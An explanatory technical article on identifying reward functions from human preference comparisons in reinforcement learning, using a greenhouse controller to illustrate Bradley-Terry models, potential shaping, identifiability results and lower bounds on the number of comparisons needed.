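# Identifying reward functions from preference data with accuracy over all states and actions

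## What it means to identify a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. A designer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. One alternative is to show a person two stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and infer the reward function from many such answers.

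Most methods that infer a reward from preferences need it to be accurate only in the states a competent agent visits. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) set a stricter target: a reward function that is accurate for every action in every state, except for differences that no comparison could reveal.

### A greenhouse with nine rewards

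A controller looks after a greenhouse for five hours and makes one decision an hour. The greenhouse is always in one of three states: cold, mild or hot. The controller has three actions: it can heat, idle, or vent by opening the roof. One action in one state makes a state-action pair, so with S = 3 states and A = 3 actions there are n = SA = 9 pairs. Suppose the grower's wishes correspond to these rewards:

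| State | Heat | Idle | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mild | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hot | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A transition rule determines how one state leads to the next. The intended next level is one level warmer after heating, one level cooler after venting, and the current level after idling. It is also the current level after heating a hot greenhouse or venting a cold one. Because of the weather, the greenhouse reaches the intended level with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1, so any state can follow any state-action pair.

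A trajectory is the record of all five hours, a sequence of five state-action pairs. Its length is the horizon, H = 5, and its return is the sum of its rewards. If the controller heats a cold greenhouse once and then idles through four mild hours, the return is 2.5 + 4 × 4 = 18.5. (Some papers discount later rewards by a constant factor per step; the greenhouse has no discounting.)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy for this table is to heat when cold, idle when mild and vent when hot. If the first hour is cold, the policy earns 2.5 in that hour and an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.8 over the weather in each later hour. Its expected return is therefore 17.7.

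The table above is the same at every hour, but Drago and colleagues also let the reward depend on the time step. A learner who cannot rule this out has 5 × 9 = 45 numbers to find.

### From rewards to choices

The learner never sees the table. It sees answers to comparisons, each of which shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better, and it needs an assumption about how those answers depend on the rewards. The usual one is

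P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = g(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)),

where G(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. The function g never decreases, takes values between 0 and 1, and satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1, so that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to one.

If g is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for paired comparisons of any kind. Christiano and colleagues applied it to short clips of an agent's behaviour. They liken it to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

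For example, three trajectories share their first four hours (heating a cold greenhouse, then idling through three mild hours) and differ only in the last. Trajectory A ends with idling in a mild greenhouse and has return 18.5, B ends with venting a mild greenhouse and has return 17.5, and C ends with heating a hot greenhouse and has return 14.5. The grower prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B to C with probability σ(3) = 0.95, and A to C with probability σ(4) = 0.98. If two trajectories had equal returns, the grower would prefer each with probability 0.5.

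The other common choice for g is the step function, which equals 1 for a positive difference, 0 for a negative one and 1/2 for a tie. It describes error-free comparisons, in which the grower always prefers A to B and would still do so if the returns differed by only 0.01. Error-free answers therefore give information only about the order of returns. Under Bradley-Terry, answers also give information about the size of the difference, because it determines how often the same question gets the same answer.

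Neither function accurately describes how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, reasoning that people make mistakes however large the gap between the options is.

The formula also assumes that people judge a trajectory by adding up its rewards, which leaves the learner with 45 unknowns in the greenhouse. Without this assumption, the learner would have to find a separate score for each of the greenhouse's 9⁵ = 59,049 trajectories. Drago and colleagues point out that each trajectory would then have to appear in at least one comparison, a requirement that grows exponentially with the horizon.

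### A good policy or an accurate reward

Whether the learner has succeeded depends on the goal. Suppose it gets eight of the nine entries right but gives heating a hot greenhouse a reward of 2.0 instead of 0. The best policy for this faulty table is still to heat when cold, idle when mild and vent when hot, so the grower loses nothing. The learner has therefore succeeded completely at policy optimisation, which aims for a policy with a high true return. Reward identification aims for a reward that is accurate at every state-action pair, and by that standard the learner has made an error equal to half the range of the table.

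Now the roof vent jams shut, so when the greenhouse is hot the controller can only idle or heat. It assigns a value of 1.5 to idling, which is correct, and 2.0 to heating. It therefore turns on the heat, and the grower loses 1.5 for every hour this happens.

In policy optimisation, reward errors outside the part of the state-action space that the optimal policy visits are harmless only if they are too small to draw the policy towards them. If the learner had valued heating a hot greenhouse at 5, the controller would have done it at every opportunity, regardless of the vent. Drago and colleagues therefore slightly understate the requirement when they describe policy optimisation as needing accuracy only in the part that the optimal policy visits.

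The goal of learning an accurate reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which predates learning from comparisons and infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The field dates from a three-page abstract by Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms and described a problem called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separated the expert's policy as much as possible from worse ones. Later work, including *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023), estimated the whole set of fitting rewards instead. The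 measure of accuracy that Drago and colleagues use for comparisons is based on the one in that paper.

Comparisons came into use because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is unlike a human's. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, which took three to five seconds per answer on average. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried. Their stated aim was to produce trajectories that the person prefers while asking as few questions as possible, which is policy optimisation.

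Much of the field has kept that aim. For example, in *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study how to identify the best policy. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, even Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) measured the error of an approximate reward by how much worse its optimal policy was. In their 2026 paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they instead aimed to identify the reward itself.

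Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations for learning a reward that is accurate over all states and actions, because they need not be confined to the expert's route. *MAVRL* (2026), which introduces a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, illustrates this with a grid-world experiment. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's paths but left large regions undetermined. Pairwise preferences covered more of the grid, but they could also lead to high reward estimates for intermediate states merely because the agent passed through them often.

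The main reason to seek accuracy over all states and actions is reuse. A policy is tied to the environment that produced it, while a reward can be given to a new agent, or to the same agent after the vent has jammed. Metelli and colleagues add interpretability, since an accurate reward can be read as an account of what the person wants, and readers can't tell which entries of a half-accurate table to trust. Drago and colleagues also claim a gain in safety. This is plausible when a disturbance pushes an agent into states it rarely sees, where it acts on whatever reward values the learner assigned. Their simulations measure the learned policy's return in the same environment, so they don't test transfer or safety, and the case for both rests on argument.

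Drago and colleagues warn that identifying a reward tends to need more comparisons than optimising a policy does. Full identification is also often unnecessary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every candidate leads to the same outcome in the intended use. A grower who will only ever run this controller in this greenhouse, for example, can ignore most of the table. The argument for accuracy everywhere is strongest when the use is still unknown. For that case, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, aim for accuracy in the reward itself.

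### Measuring the error of a learned reward

The obvious measure is the largest error over all state-action pairs (s, a) and time steps h, max |r(s, a, h) − r̂(s, a, h)|, where r is the true reward and r̂ is the learned one. Taking the maximum makes the standard global, because accurate estimates for mild weather cannot offset one large error for hot weather.

Applied directly, though, this number can be large even when the learned reward predicts every comparison correctly. Adding 10 to every reward in the greenhouse raises every return by 50, which leaves the differences between returns and the grower's answers unchanged. The raw error is then 10, yet no experiment with comparisons could detect it. Adding a constant to every reward at a single hour is also undetectable, because every trajectory passes through that hour exactly once. Under the Bradley-Terry model this leaves one free constant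 per step, so only 40 independent differences among the 45 unknown numbers can be learned. Christiano and colleagues met this problem in practice and shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. With error-free comparisons the learner cannot detect a change of scale either, because doubling every reward leaves the order of all trajectories intact. Some changes to the reward can alter comparisons without ever changing the optimal policies. One example is potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state.

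The remedy is to compare sets of rewards. The compatible set C contains every reward function that implies the same answer probabilities as the true one for all pairs of trajectories. (Work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the name feasible set for the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour.) The comparisons that the learner has actually made give it an estimated set Ĉ. Both sets usually have infinitely many members, and the distance between them is the Hausdorff distance:

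d(C, Ĉ) = max { sup over r in C of inf over r̂ in Ĉ of ‖r − r̂‖ , sup over r̂ in Ĉ of inf over r in C of ‖r − r̂‖ },

where ‖r − r̂‖ is the largest error from before, and "sup" and "inf" are the largest and smallest values (or their limits).

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. For the sets of numbers {1, 4} and {2, 9}, the members of {1, 4} lie at distances 1 and 2 from their nearest neighbours, and the members of {2, 9} lie at distances 1 and 5, so the Hausdorff distance is 5. Both directions matter for rewards. Every member of C needs a near neighbour in Ĉ so that the learner does not lose any compatible reward, and every member of Ĉ needs a near neighbour in C so that any reward the learner picks from its estimated set is close to a compatible one.

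Two entries of the greenhouse table, idling and venting in mild weather at the same hour, have true rewards 4 and 3. A learner estimates them as 14.4 and 13, so the raw errors are 10.4 and 10. But Bradley-Terry comparisons determine only the gap between the rewards, which is 1 in truth and 1.4 in the estimate. Subtracting 10.2 from both estimates keeps their gap and gives 4.2 and 2.8, each off by 0.2. If rewards may take any value, 0.2 is exactly the Hausdorff distance between the set of all pairs with gap 1 and the set of all pairs with gap 1.4, because the best constant splits the discrepancy of 0.4 evenly between the two entries.

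Because people's answers are partly random, no method can achieve a small distance every time. A method has an (ε, δ) guarantee if the probability that d(C, Ĉ) exceeds ε is at most δ, whatever the true reward. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every reward in the learner's set lies within 0.2 of a compatible reward at all nine pairs and all five hours. If the answers are error-free, they aren't random, so δ can be zero.

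A guarantee of this kind also limits the error in evaluating and choosing policies. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each hourly reward is off by at most 0.2 after the constants are removed, the estimated five-hour return of any policy is off by at most 1, and the policy with the highest estimated return falls short of the true best by at most 2. Metelli and colleagues proved the general version for inverse reinforcement learning, where the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. The calculation doesn't use the transition rule, so the bound of 2 still holds if the weather changes. The converse fails because a reward with a large error can still produce a perfect policy, as the faulty entry for heating a hot greenhouse showed.

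This standard cannot be met in some settings. If the learner can observe only trajectories that some policy produces, and a state almost never occurs, the learner cannot control the largest error over all states. For that case, Metelli and colleagues propose a weaker measure, the expected error under whichever policy makes it largest, so that rare states count only as often as an agent can reach them. Drago and colleagues keep the maximum over all states. They assume that the learner can construct any trajectory and show it to the person without interacting with the environment, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their approach.

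## What unlimited comparisons can and cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues restrict comparisons to trajectories that the environment can produce, and ask what would still be unknown about the reward after infinitely many answers. What remains unknown depends greatly on whether people compare whole episodes or shorter pieces of behaviour.

### Sorting rewards by the data they produce

The method treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into data. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, f(R) is the complete list of answer probabilities under the reward R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce identical data and belong to the same group. A learner with unlimited data can find the group that contains the true reward, but cannot tell which reward in that group is the true one.

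A use of the reward is also a function, g. If the use is to find good behaviour, g(R) can be the set of optimal policies, and two rewards with the same g are equally good for that purpose. Ambiguity in the data does no harm if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

which means that every group formed by the data lies inside a single group formed by the use.

Suppose there are only four candidate rewards, A to D, and comparisons cannot distinguish A from B. If A, B and C share their optimal policies, the learner can pick A or B at random without making its policy worse. If A has different optimal policies from the rest, picking at random may lead to bad behaviour. More comparisons will not help, and neither will better processing, because whatever a learner computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data.

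The groups are usually infinite, so Skalse and colleagues describe them by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged. Their environments have finitely many states and actions. Episodes go on forever, and a factor γ between 0 and 1 discounts later rewards. Moving to a terminal state, where every reward is zero, represents the end of an episode. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. A transition (s, a, s′) is possible if the environment can produce it, and reachable if it occurs in some possible episode that begins in an initial state.

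### Comparing fragments

A fragment is a finite sequence of possible transitions that may begin in any state. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors are fragments. If people compare possible fragments of every length, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly (Theorem 3.8), but do not constrain the rewards of impossible transitions.

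The proof needs just one type of comparison, between a single transition and a fragment of length zero, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. The probability p of preferring the transition is σ(βR(s, a, s′)), where β is a known number that determines how sharply the answers respond to differences in return. (The greenhouse uses β = 1.) Solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

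If the grower prefers an hour of idling in a hot greenhouse to nothing in 82% of answers, the reward for that hour is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. This also determines the additive constant, which comparisons normally leave undetermined.

It is strange to ask a person whether an hour in the greenhouse is better than no hour, and the formula works only if the grower takes "no better than nothing" to mean a reward of exactly zero. Skalse and colleagues say the theorem is strong because the comparisons are so flexible, and they leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. If the two fragments in a comparison always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward again has no effect on the comparisons.

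### Comparing whole episodes

If people compare only whole episodes that begin in an initial state, two kinds of change to the reward function go undetected (Theorem 3.9). One is any change to the rewards of unreachable transitions, which no episode contains. The other is potential shaping with the same potential at all initial states.

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state, with zero for terminal states. The shaped reward is

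R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over the first n steps of an episode that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. All that survives is

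γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potential is bounded because there are finitely many states, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. The return of a whole episode is therefore G′ = G − Φ(s₀). If every initial state has the same potential k, every return falls by k, so the differences between returns stay the same, and so do the answer probabilities.

The converse also holds, so apart from unreachable transitions nothing else is hidden. Suppose that the returns under R and R′ differ by the same constant k on every possible episode. Pick a reachable state s and a path of n steps that leads to it from an initial state. However the episode continues, its return is the return of the path plus γⁿ times the return of the continuation. The totals differ by k and the path is fixed, so the two returns of the continuation must differ by an amount that depends only on s. Call this amount Φ(s). The reward of a transition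 is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′, which gives

R′(s, a, s′) = [G − Φ(s)] − γ[G₊ − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where G is the return from s under R and G₊ is the return from s′. That is potential shaping.

With unlimited data, a learner can determine every episode's return up to a shared constant by comparing each episode with one reference episode. If people reported each episode's exact return instead, the only additional information would be the value of that constant (Theorem 3.7).

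### An error of 10 that no full day reveals

Suppose the greenhouse is sealed against the weather, so that each action always produces the intended level, and every five-hour day starts mild. The reward may differ from hour to hour, which fits the theorem if we treat the hour as part of the state. The sum telescopes without discounting because the potential after the last hour is zero.

Give a hot greenhouse in the second hour a potential of 10, and leave all other potentials at 0. Four of the 45 rewards change:

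| Hour | State and action | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, heat | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | Hot, heat | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | Hot, idle | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| 2 | Hot, vent | 3.5 | −6.5 |

The altered reward for heating in the first hour is 10 higher than the original. The greenhouse is hot in the second hour only if the controller heated it in the first, so the extra 10 is always lost an hour later. Heating, venting and then idling through three mild hours returns 2 + 3.5 + 12 = 17.5 with the original rewards and 12 − 6.5 + 12 = 17.5 with the altered ones. The two returns are equal for all 243 possible days. Adding 3 to each of the three rewards for a mild first hour would raise every return by 3, and comparisons between days couldn't reveal that change either.

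A fragment that stops after one hour separates the two reward functions. Suppose the grower compares heating a mild greenhouse in the first hour with idling in it. With the original rewards of 2 and 4, the grower chooses heating with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. With the altered rewards of 12 and 4, the probability is σ(8) = 0.9997. A fragment that covers the first two hours would not separate the reward functions, because it includes both the gain and the loss.

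The error would also have been detectable if weather allowed any state to follow any action. The extra 10 would then have to be added only on days when the greenhouse actually turned hot, which is impossible for a reward that depends only on the state and action. The only remaining potentials have the same value for every state within an hour. Provided that days can start in any state, this leaves one free constant per hour. Skalse and colleagues make the general point in an appendix that restricting the reward to state-action pairs rules out much potential shaping in random environments but none in deterministic ones.

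### Showing sequences that cannot happen

Drago and colleagues get down to one constant per hour in every environment, the sealed greenhouse included, because their learner may show any sequence of state-action pairs. It takes a trajectory, replaces the pair at hour h with another pair, and leaves the other hours alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model the inverse sigmoid of the answer probability is then

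r(s, a, h) − r(s′, a′, h),

the gap between two rewards at the same hour. Eight such gaps link the nine pairs of an hour, so 40 comparisons with known probabilities are enough for all five hours.

In the sealed greenhouse, one of these comparisons might be between a day of idling through five mild hours and a day on which the controller heats a mild greenhouse and then idles through four mild hours. The second day is impossible, because heating would have made the greenhouse hot. Its return is 18 with the original rewards and 28 with the altered ones, while the day of idling returns 20 with both. The telescoping sum requires each transition to end in the state where the next one begins. The impossible day doesn't meet this condition, so it includes the gain of 10 without the matching loss.

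For the sealed greenhouse the free numbers can be counted:

| What the grower compares | Independent numbers learned, of 45 | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Possible days from a mild start | 26 | 13 potentials and 6 unreachable rewards |
| Any sequences of five state-action pairs | 40 | One constant per hour |
| Possible one-hour fragments, from any hour | 44 | One constant |
| Possible fragments of any length, including zero | 45 | Nothing |

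The 13 potentials consist of one for the mild start and three for each later hour. The six unreachable rewards are those for a cold or hot greenhouse in the first hour.

A grower who really does add up hourly rewards could judge an impossible day, because the two sequences differ in a single hour and the other four can be ignored. But people tend to judge an action by what it leads to. A grower who sees the heating go on in a mild greenhouse may count the unpleasant hot hour against it straight away, even though the next entry in the sequence is mild. If the grower doesn't count the heat again an hour later, they are in effect using a shaped reward. That habit would not change any answers about possible days, but it would change the answers about impossible ones. Those answers provide all the information that removes potential shaping, so the learner would end up with the wrong table.

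One-hour fragments are at least physically possible, and a learner can cut them from recordings. But the same worry applies, since the grower has to ignore whatever would have come next.

The simulations by Drago and colleagues don't settle the matter. They used computer-generated answers, and their random transition probabilities meant that practically any state could follow any other. If the learner can show only whole episodes it has produced by interaction, the larger ambiguity of Theorem 3.9 returns wherever the environment's rules allow it.

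### Why most of this is harmless in a fixed environment

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards without changing its optimal policy. It also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

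Within one known environment, many more changes to the reward are acceptable. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the changes that preserve the optimal policies there, which include potential shaping and making any inferior action even worse. Even with the altered reward of 12 for heating, an agent that plans for the whole day will still idle for a return of 20, because no day that starts with heating returns more than 17.5. If the day ended after one hour, the agent would heat. Errors at unreachable transitions are also harmless, because the agent never makes those transitions.

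When all initial states share the potential k, potential shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by k, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which policy is best. This is useful because practical algorithms often miss the optimum and have to choose among imperfect policies. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still rank other policies differently. This follows because a finite environment has finitely many combinations of optimal actions but uncountably many reward functions that disagree about the ranking of policies.

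Bradley-Terry comparisons therefore identify the reward function precisely enough for policy optimisation, whether people compare fragments or whole episodes. Most of the other data sources that Skalse and colleagues examine do too. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception, because they don't show how much better one option is than another.

The same test can rank comparisons against demonstrations. In the sealed greenhouse, an expert who never errs idles all day, and the learner finds out only that idling is best. An expert who sometimes errs, but less often when the mistake would lose more reward, reveals much more. For rewards on state-action pairs, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, with a standard model of such an expert, demonstrations identify the reward only up to potential shaping, however rich the data. In an environment with a single initial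 state, comparisons of whole episodes leave exactly the same ambiguity. So, given unlimited data, the advantage of comparisons comes from fragments and from sequences that no expert would produce.

A second environment can also remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that demonstrations in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules identify the reward up to a constant. A potential that cancels out under one set of rules generally does not cancel out under the other.

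### What the results assume about the answers

Everything above assumes that the learner knows how people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not give information about the sizes of the rewards.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each option a mean reward and its own noise level, and the learner has to estimate both. Comparisons then no longer determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards and noise levels leaves every answer probability unchanged. The paper recovers the scale by adding judgements of single options against two fixed thresholds.

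The learner can identify less about the reward when it doesn't know how reliable each person is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies comparisons from several people whose reliability is unknown and may be negative, meaning that a person tends to pick the worse option. If shared comparisons link all of these people, the learner can identify the reward up to an added constant and a nonzero multiplier. The multiplier can be negative, so without some outside reason to trust at least one person, the learner cannot distinguish the true reward from the same reward with its sign flipped.

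Even unlimited answers must also cover enough different questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that comparisons identify reward differences only "on the covered comparison support". For example, a million answers about mild hours leave the rewards for hot hours undetermined.

No learner has unlimited answers. Suppose the gap between two trajectories is 8 under one candidate reward and 10 under another. The grower would pick the worse trajectory about 3.4 times in 10,000 under the first candidate and about 0.5 times in 10,000 under the second. Infinite data would distinguish the two, but a real learner would have to repeat the same question many thousands of times to do so.

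## How many comparisons are needed when answers are error-free

If the grower never makes a mistake, the learner gains nothing by asking a question twice, so we count only the different comparisons it needs. Drago and colleagues call a set of comparisons sufficient if the rewards that fit its answers are exactly the compatible set, so that no further comparison could rule out any more rewards. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one comparison makes it insufficient.

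For example, suppose a greenhouse day lasts only one hour. Each trajectory is then a single state-action pair, and a set of comparisons is sufficient if its answers determine the order of all nine pairs. From best to worst, that order is mild idle (4.0), hot vent (3.5), mild vent (3.0), cold heat (2.5), mild heat (2.0), hot idle (1.5), cold idle (1.0), cold vent (0.5) and hot heat (0.0). The eight comparisons between neighbours are sufficient because the other answers follow by transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). The set is also minimal, since no chain of other answers can show which of two neighbours is better. But a learner that doesn't know the order yet also has to find out which pairs are neighbours, and this takes most of the comparisons.

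### Sorting each hour

With five-hour days, the learner needs to know at least how the nine pairs rank at every hour. It can compare two pairs at a given hour by showing two trajectories that differ only at that hour.

Suppose the learner must choose all its comparisons before it sees any answers. If it leaves out the comparison between two pairs, they may turn out to be adjacent in the ranking, and then it can't tell from the other answers which is better. It therefore needs all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for each hour, which gives the lower bound of H·n(n − 1)/2 in Theorem 4.1. For the greenhouse, this is 5 × 36 = 180 comparisons.

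A learner that chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers can use transitivity to skip many comparisons. Its task at each hour is ordinary sorting, so Drago and colleagues apply the standard lower bound for sorting and get a total of order H·n·log₂ n (Theorem 4.2). For example, nine pairs have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, and in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of those that remain. Eighteen answers can distinguish only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 orders, so the learner needs at least 19 per hour, or 95 for five hours sorted separately. (These counts are calculated from log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5; the theorem gives only the rate of growth.) Binary insertion, which finds the place of each new item by repeatedly halving the sorted list, comes close to this bound, with at most 21 comparisons per hour, or 105 in total.

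The bounds in both theorems apply to a learner whose method has to work for every possible reward function. The wording of the theorems suggests that a single reward function can require this many comparisons, but that can't be right in a one-hour day, because for any order of the nine pairs, eight comparisons between neighbours in that order are enough to establish it.

### The price of one missing answer

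According to Theorem 4.3, dropping a single comparison from a minimal set can make the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the compatible set as large as R_max, the largest reward allowed. A learner therefore can't count on skipping a few comparisons and getting a reward that is only slightly wrong.

The proof removes the comparison between two trajectories that are neighbours in the grower's order. The remaining answers fit either order of the two, so the learner's estimated set contains some rewards with the right order and some with the wrong one. Since the answers give only the order, a reward with the right order can give one trajectory almost nothing and the other almost R_max, while a reward with the wrong order can swap these values. The two rewards differ by R_max − 2ε, where ε is a small number that leaves room for the other trajectories, and this difference approaches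 R_max as ε shrinks.

In the one-hour greenhouse, let R_max be 4 and suppose the learner never compares hot idle with mild heat. The answers to its other comparisons are consistent with a reward table in which the three worst pairs have rewards just above 0, the four best have rewards just below 4, hot idle has 3.9 instead of its true 1.5, and mild heat has 0.1 instead of its true 2.0.

However, the bound of R_max appears too high by a factor of two. The Hausdorff distance is measured from each reward to the nearest member of the other set, but the proof uses two rewards that aren't nearest to each other. Shrinking all the differences in a table preserves its order, so the compatible set contains tables in which every entry is almost exactly R_max/2. No reward between 0 and R_max is further than R_max/2 from such a table. The proof also assumes that the returns of the two trajectories can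 vary freely. This is correct for a one-hour day, but over several hours the remaining answers may limit how far apart the returns can be.

For one-hour days, the conclusion still holds after the correction, because an error of R_max/2 is no better than guessing. A table filled with 2s is within 2 of every possible greenhouse table and requires no comparisons.

The same argument shows why Drago and colleagues need additive rewards. If the grower judged each five-hour day as a whole, any two trajectories next to each other in the ranking could swap places without changing any other answer. The learner would therefore have to sort all 59,049 trajectories, which takes at least log₂(59,049!) ≈ 850,000 answers.

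### Trade-offs between hours

Even with additive rewards, sorting the pairs within each hour isn't enough, because the compatible set depends on the order of whole days. Suppose days X and Y differ only in their first two hours. On day X the controller idles in a mild first hour (4.0) and idles in a cold second hour (1.0). On day Y it vents in a mild first hour (3.0) and heats in a cold second hour (2.5). Y earns 5.5 over these hours and X earns 5.0, so the grower prefers Y. If the first-hour reward for mild idle rises from 4.0 to 5.0, X earns 6.0 and the grower prefers X. The order within each hour stays the same, because mild idle was already the best pair in the first hour. A learner that has only sorted each hour therefore can't distinguish these two reward functions.

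Settling all such trade-offs can take many more comparisons than sorting the hours. In a two-hour day where neighbouring pairs are 0.50 apart in the first hour and 0.51 apart in the second, moving up one rank in the second hour is always slightly better than moving up one rank in the first. Each hour has eight one-rank moves, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 comparisons between a move in one hour and a move in the other.

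None of these 64 answers follows from the rest. Widening one comparison's first-hour gap to 0.506 and narrowing its second-hour gap to 0.504 reverses only that comparison's answer. Each of the other 63 comparisons contains at most one of the two altered gaps, which isn't enough to reverse it, and comparisons between moves of several ranks have larger margins, so they don't reverse either. The learner therefore needs all 64 answers, even if it guesses every one correctly beforehand.

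Computer scientists call the two-hour problem "sorting A + B". Given two lists of n numbers, the task is to put in order all the sums of one number from each list. *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) cites a 1976 proof by Fredman that, for a method that can only compare sums, on the order of n² comparisons are necessary and sufficient. For n = 1,000 that is about a million comparisons, ignoring constant factors, while sorting the two lists separately takes about 20,000.

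The 64-question example extends to longer days. Suppose one rank in the fifth hour is worth slightly more than one rank in each of the first four hours combined, and the gaps are such that no other kinds of move nearly tie. Choosing one of the eight gaps in each hour gives 8⁵ = 32,768 of these close comparisons. Changing the five gaps in any one of them by a little more than a fifth of the margin reverses that comparison and no other, so the learner needs at least (n − 1)^H comparisons for a reward like this.

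Even with additive rewards, the worst-case number of comparisons grows exponentially with the horizon when answers are error-free and the learner wants the exact compatible set. Drago and colleagues prove only lower bounds for error-free answers and give no algorithm that matches those bounds.

Fixing every question in advance requires even more comparisons. At each hour, the two trajectories in a comparison either have the same pair or differ in one of 9 × 8 = 72 ways. This gives (73⁵ − 1)/2, or about 1.04 billion, non-equivalent comparisons. For each one, some reward function makes the two trajectories almost tie while all other comparisons have clear answers. A list of questions that works for every reward function must therefore contain all 1.04 billion, compared with the 180 in the lower bound.

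### Typical cases and richer questions

The worst cases depend on many near-ties, and a typical reward may be much easier to learn. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study how to rank N items whose positions in a d-dimensional space are known. Their results cover the case where a person scores each item by a weighted sum of its coordinates and the learner doesn't know the weights. Trajectories fit this case because each one is a list of 45 zeros and ones that marks which state-action pair occurs at which hour, and the weights are the rewards.

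This structure rules out almost all orders. N unrelated items have N! possible orders, but for items in d dimensions the number grows only like N²ᵈ, so about 2d·log₂ N answers could in principle identify the right one. The algorithm of Jamieson and Nowak adds the items one at a time in random order. It compares a new item with an earlier one only if the answer doesn't already follow from previous answers and the positions of the items. When the algorithm adds the k-th item, each of the k − 1 comparisons with earlier items has a probability of order 1/k² of still being undetermined. The expected number of questions for that item is therefore of order 1/k, and the sum over all items grows like log N. When the dimension is included, the average total number of questions is at most a constant multiple of d·log N. In the greenhouse, d·log₂ N is 45 × 15.8, or about 710.

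This average isn't a guarantee for trajectories. It assumes that all possible orders are equally likely and that the items are in general position, with no special alignments. Trajectories have many such alignments, since 6,561 pairs of them differ only by idling instead of venting in a mild first hour. The algorithm would still find the right order, but the proof doesn't limit the number of comparisons it would need. Jamieson and Nowak also describe two-dimensional arrangements that can require N − 1 comparisons even when the items are in general position. They show that a learner that picks comparisons at random needs almost all possible comparisons, which agrees with the count of 1.04 billion.

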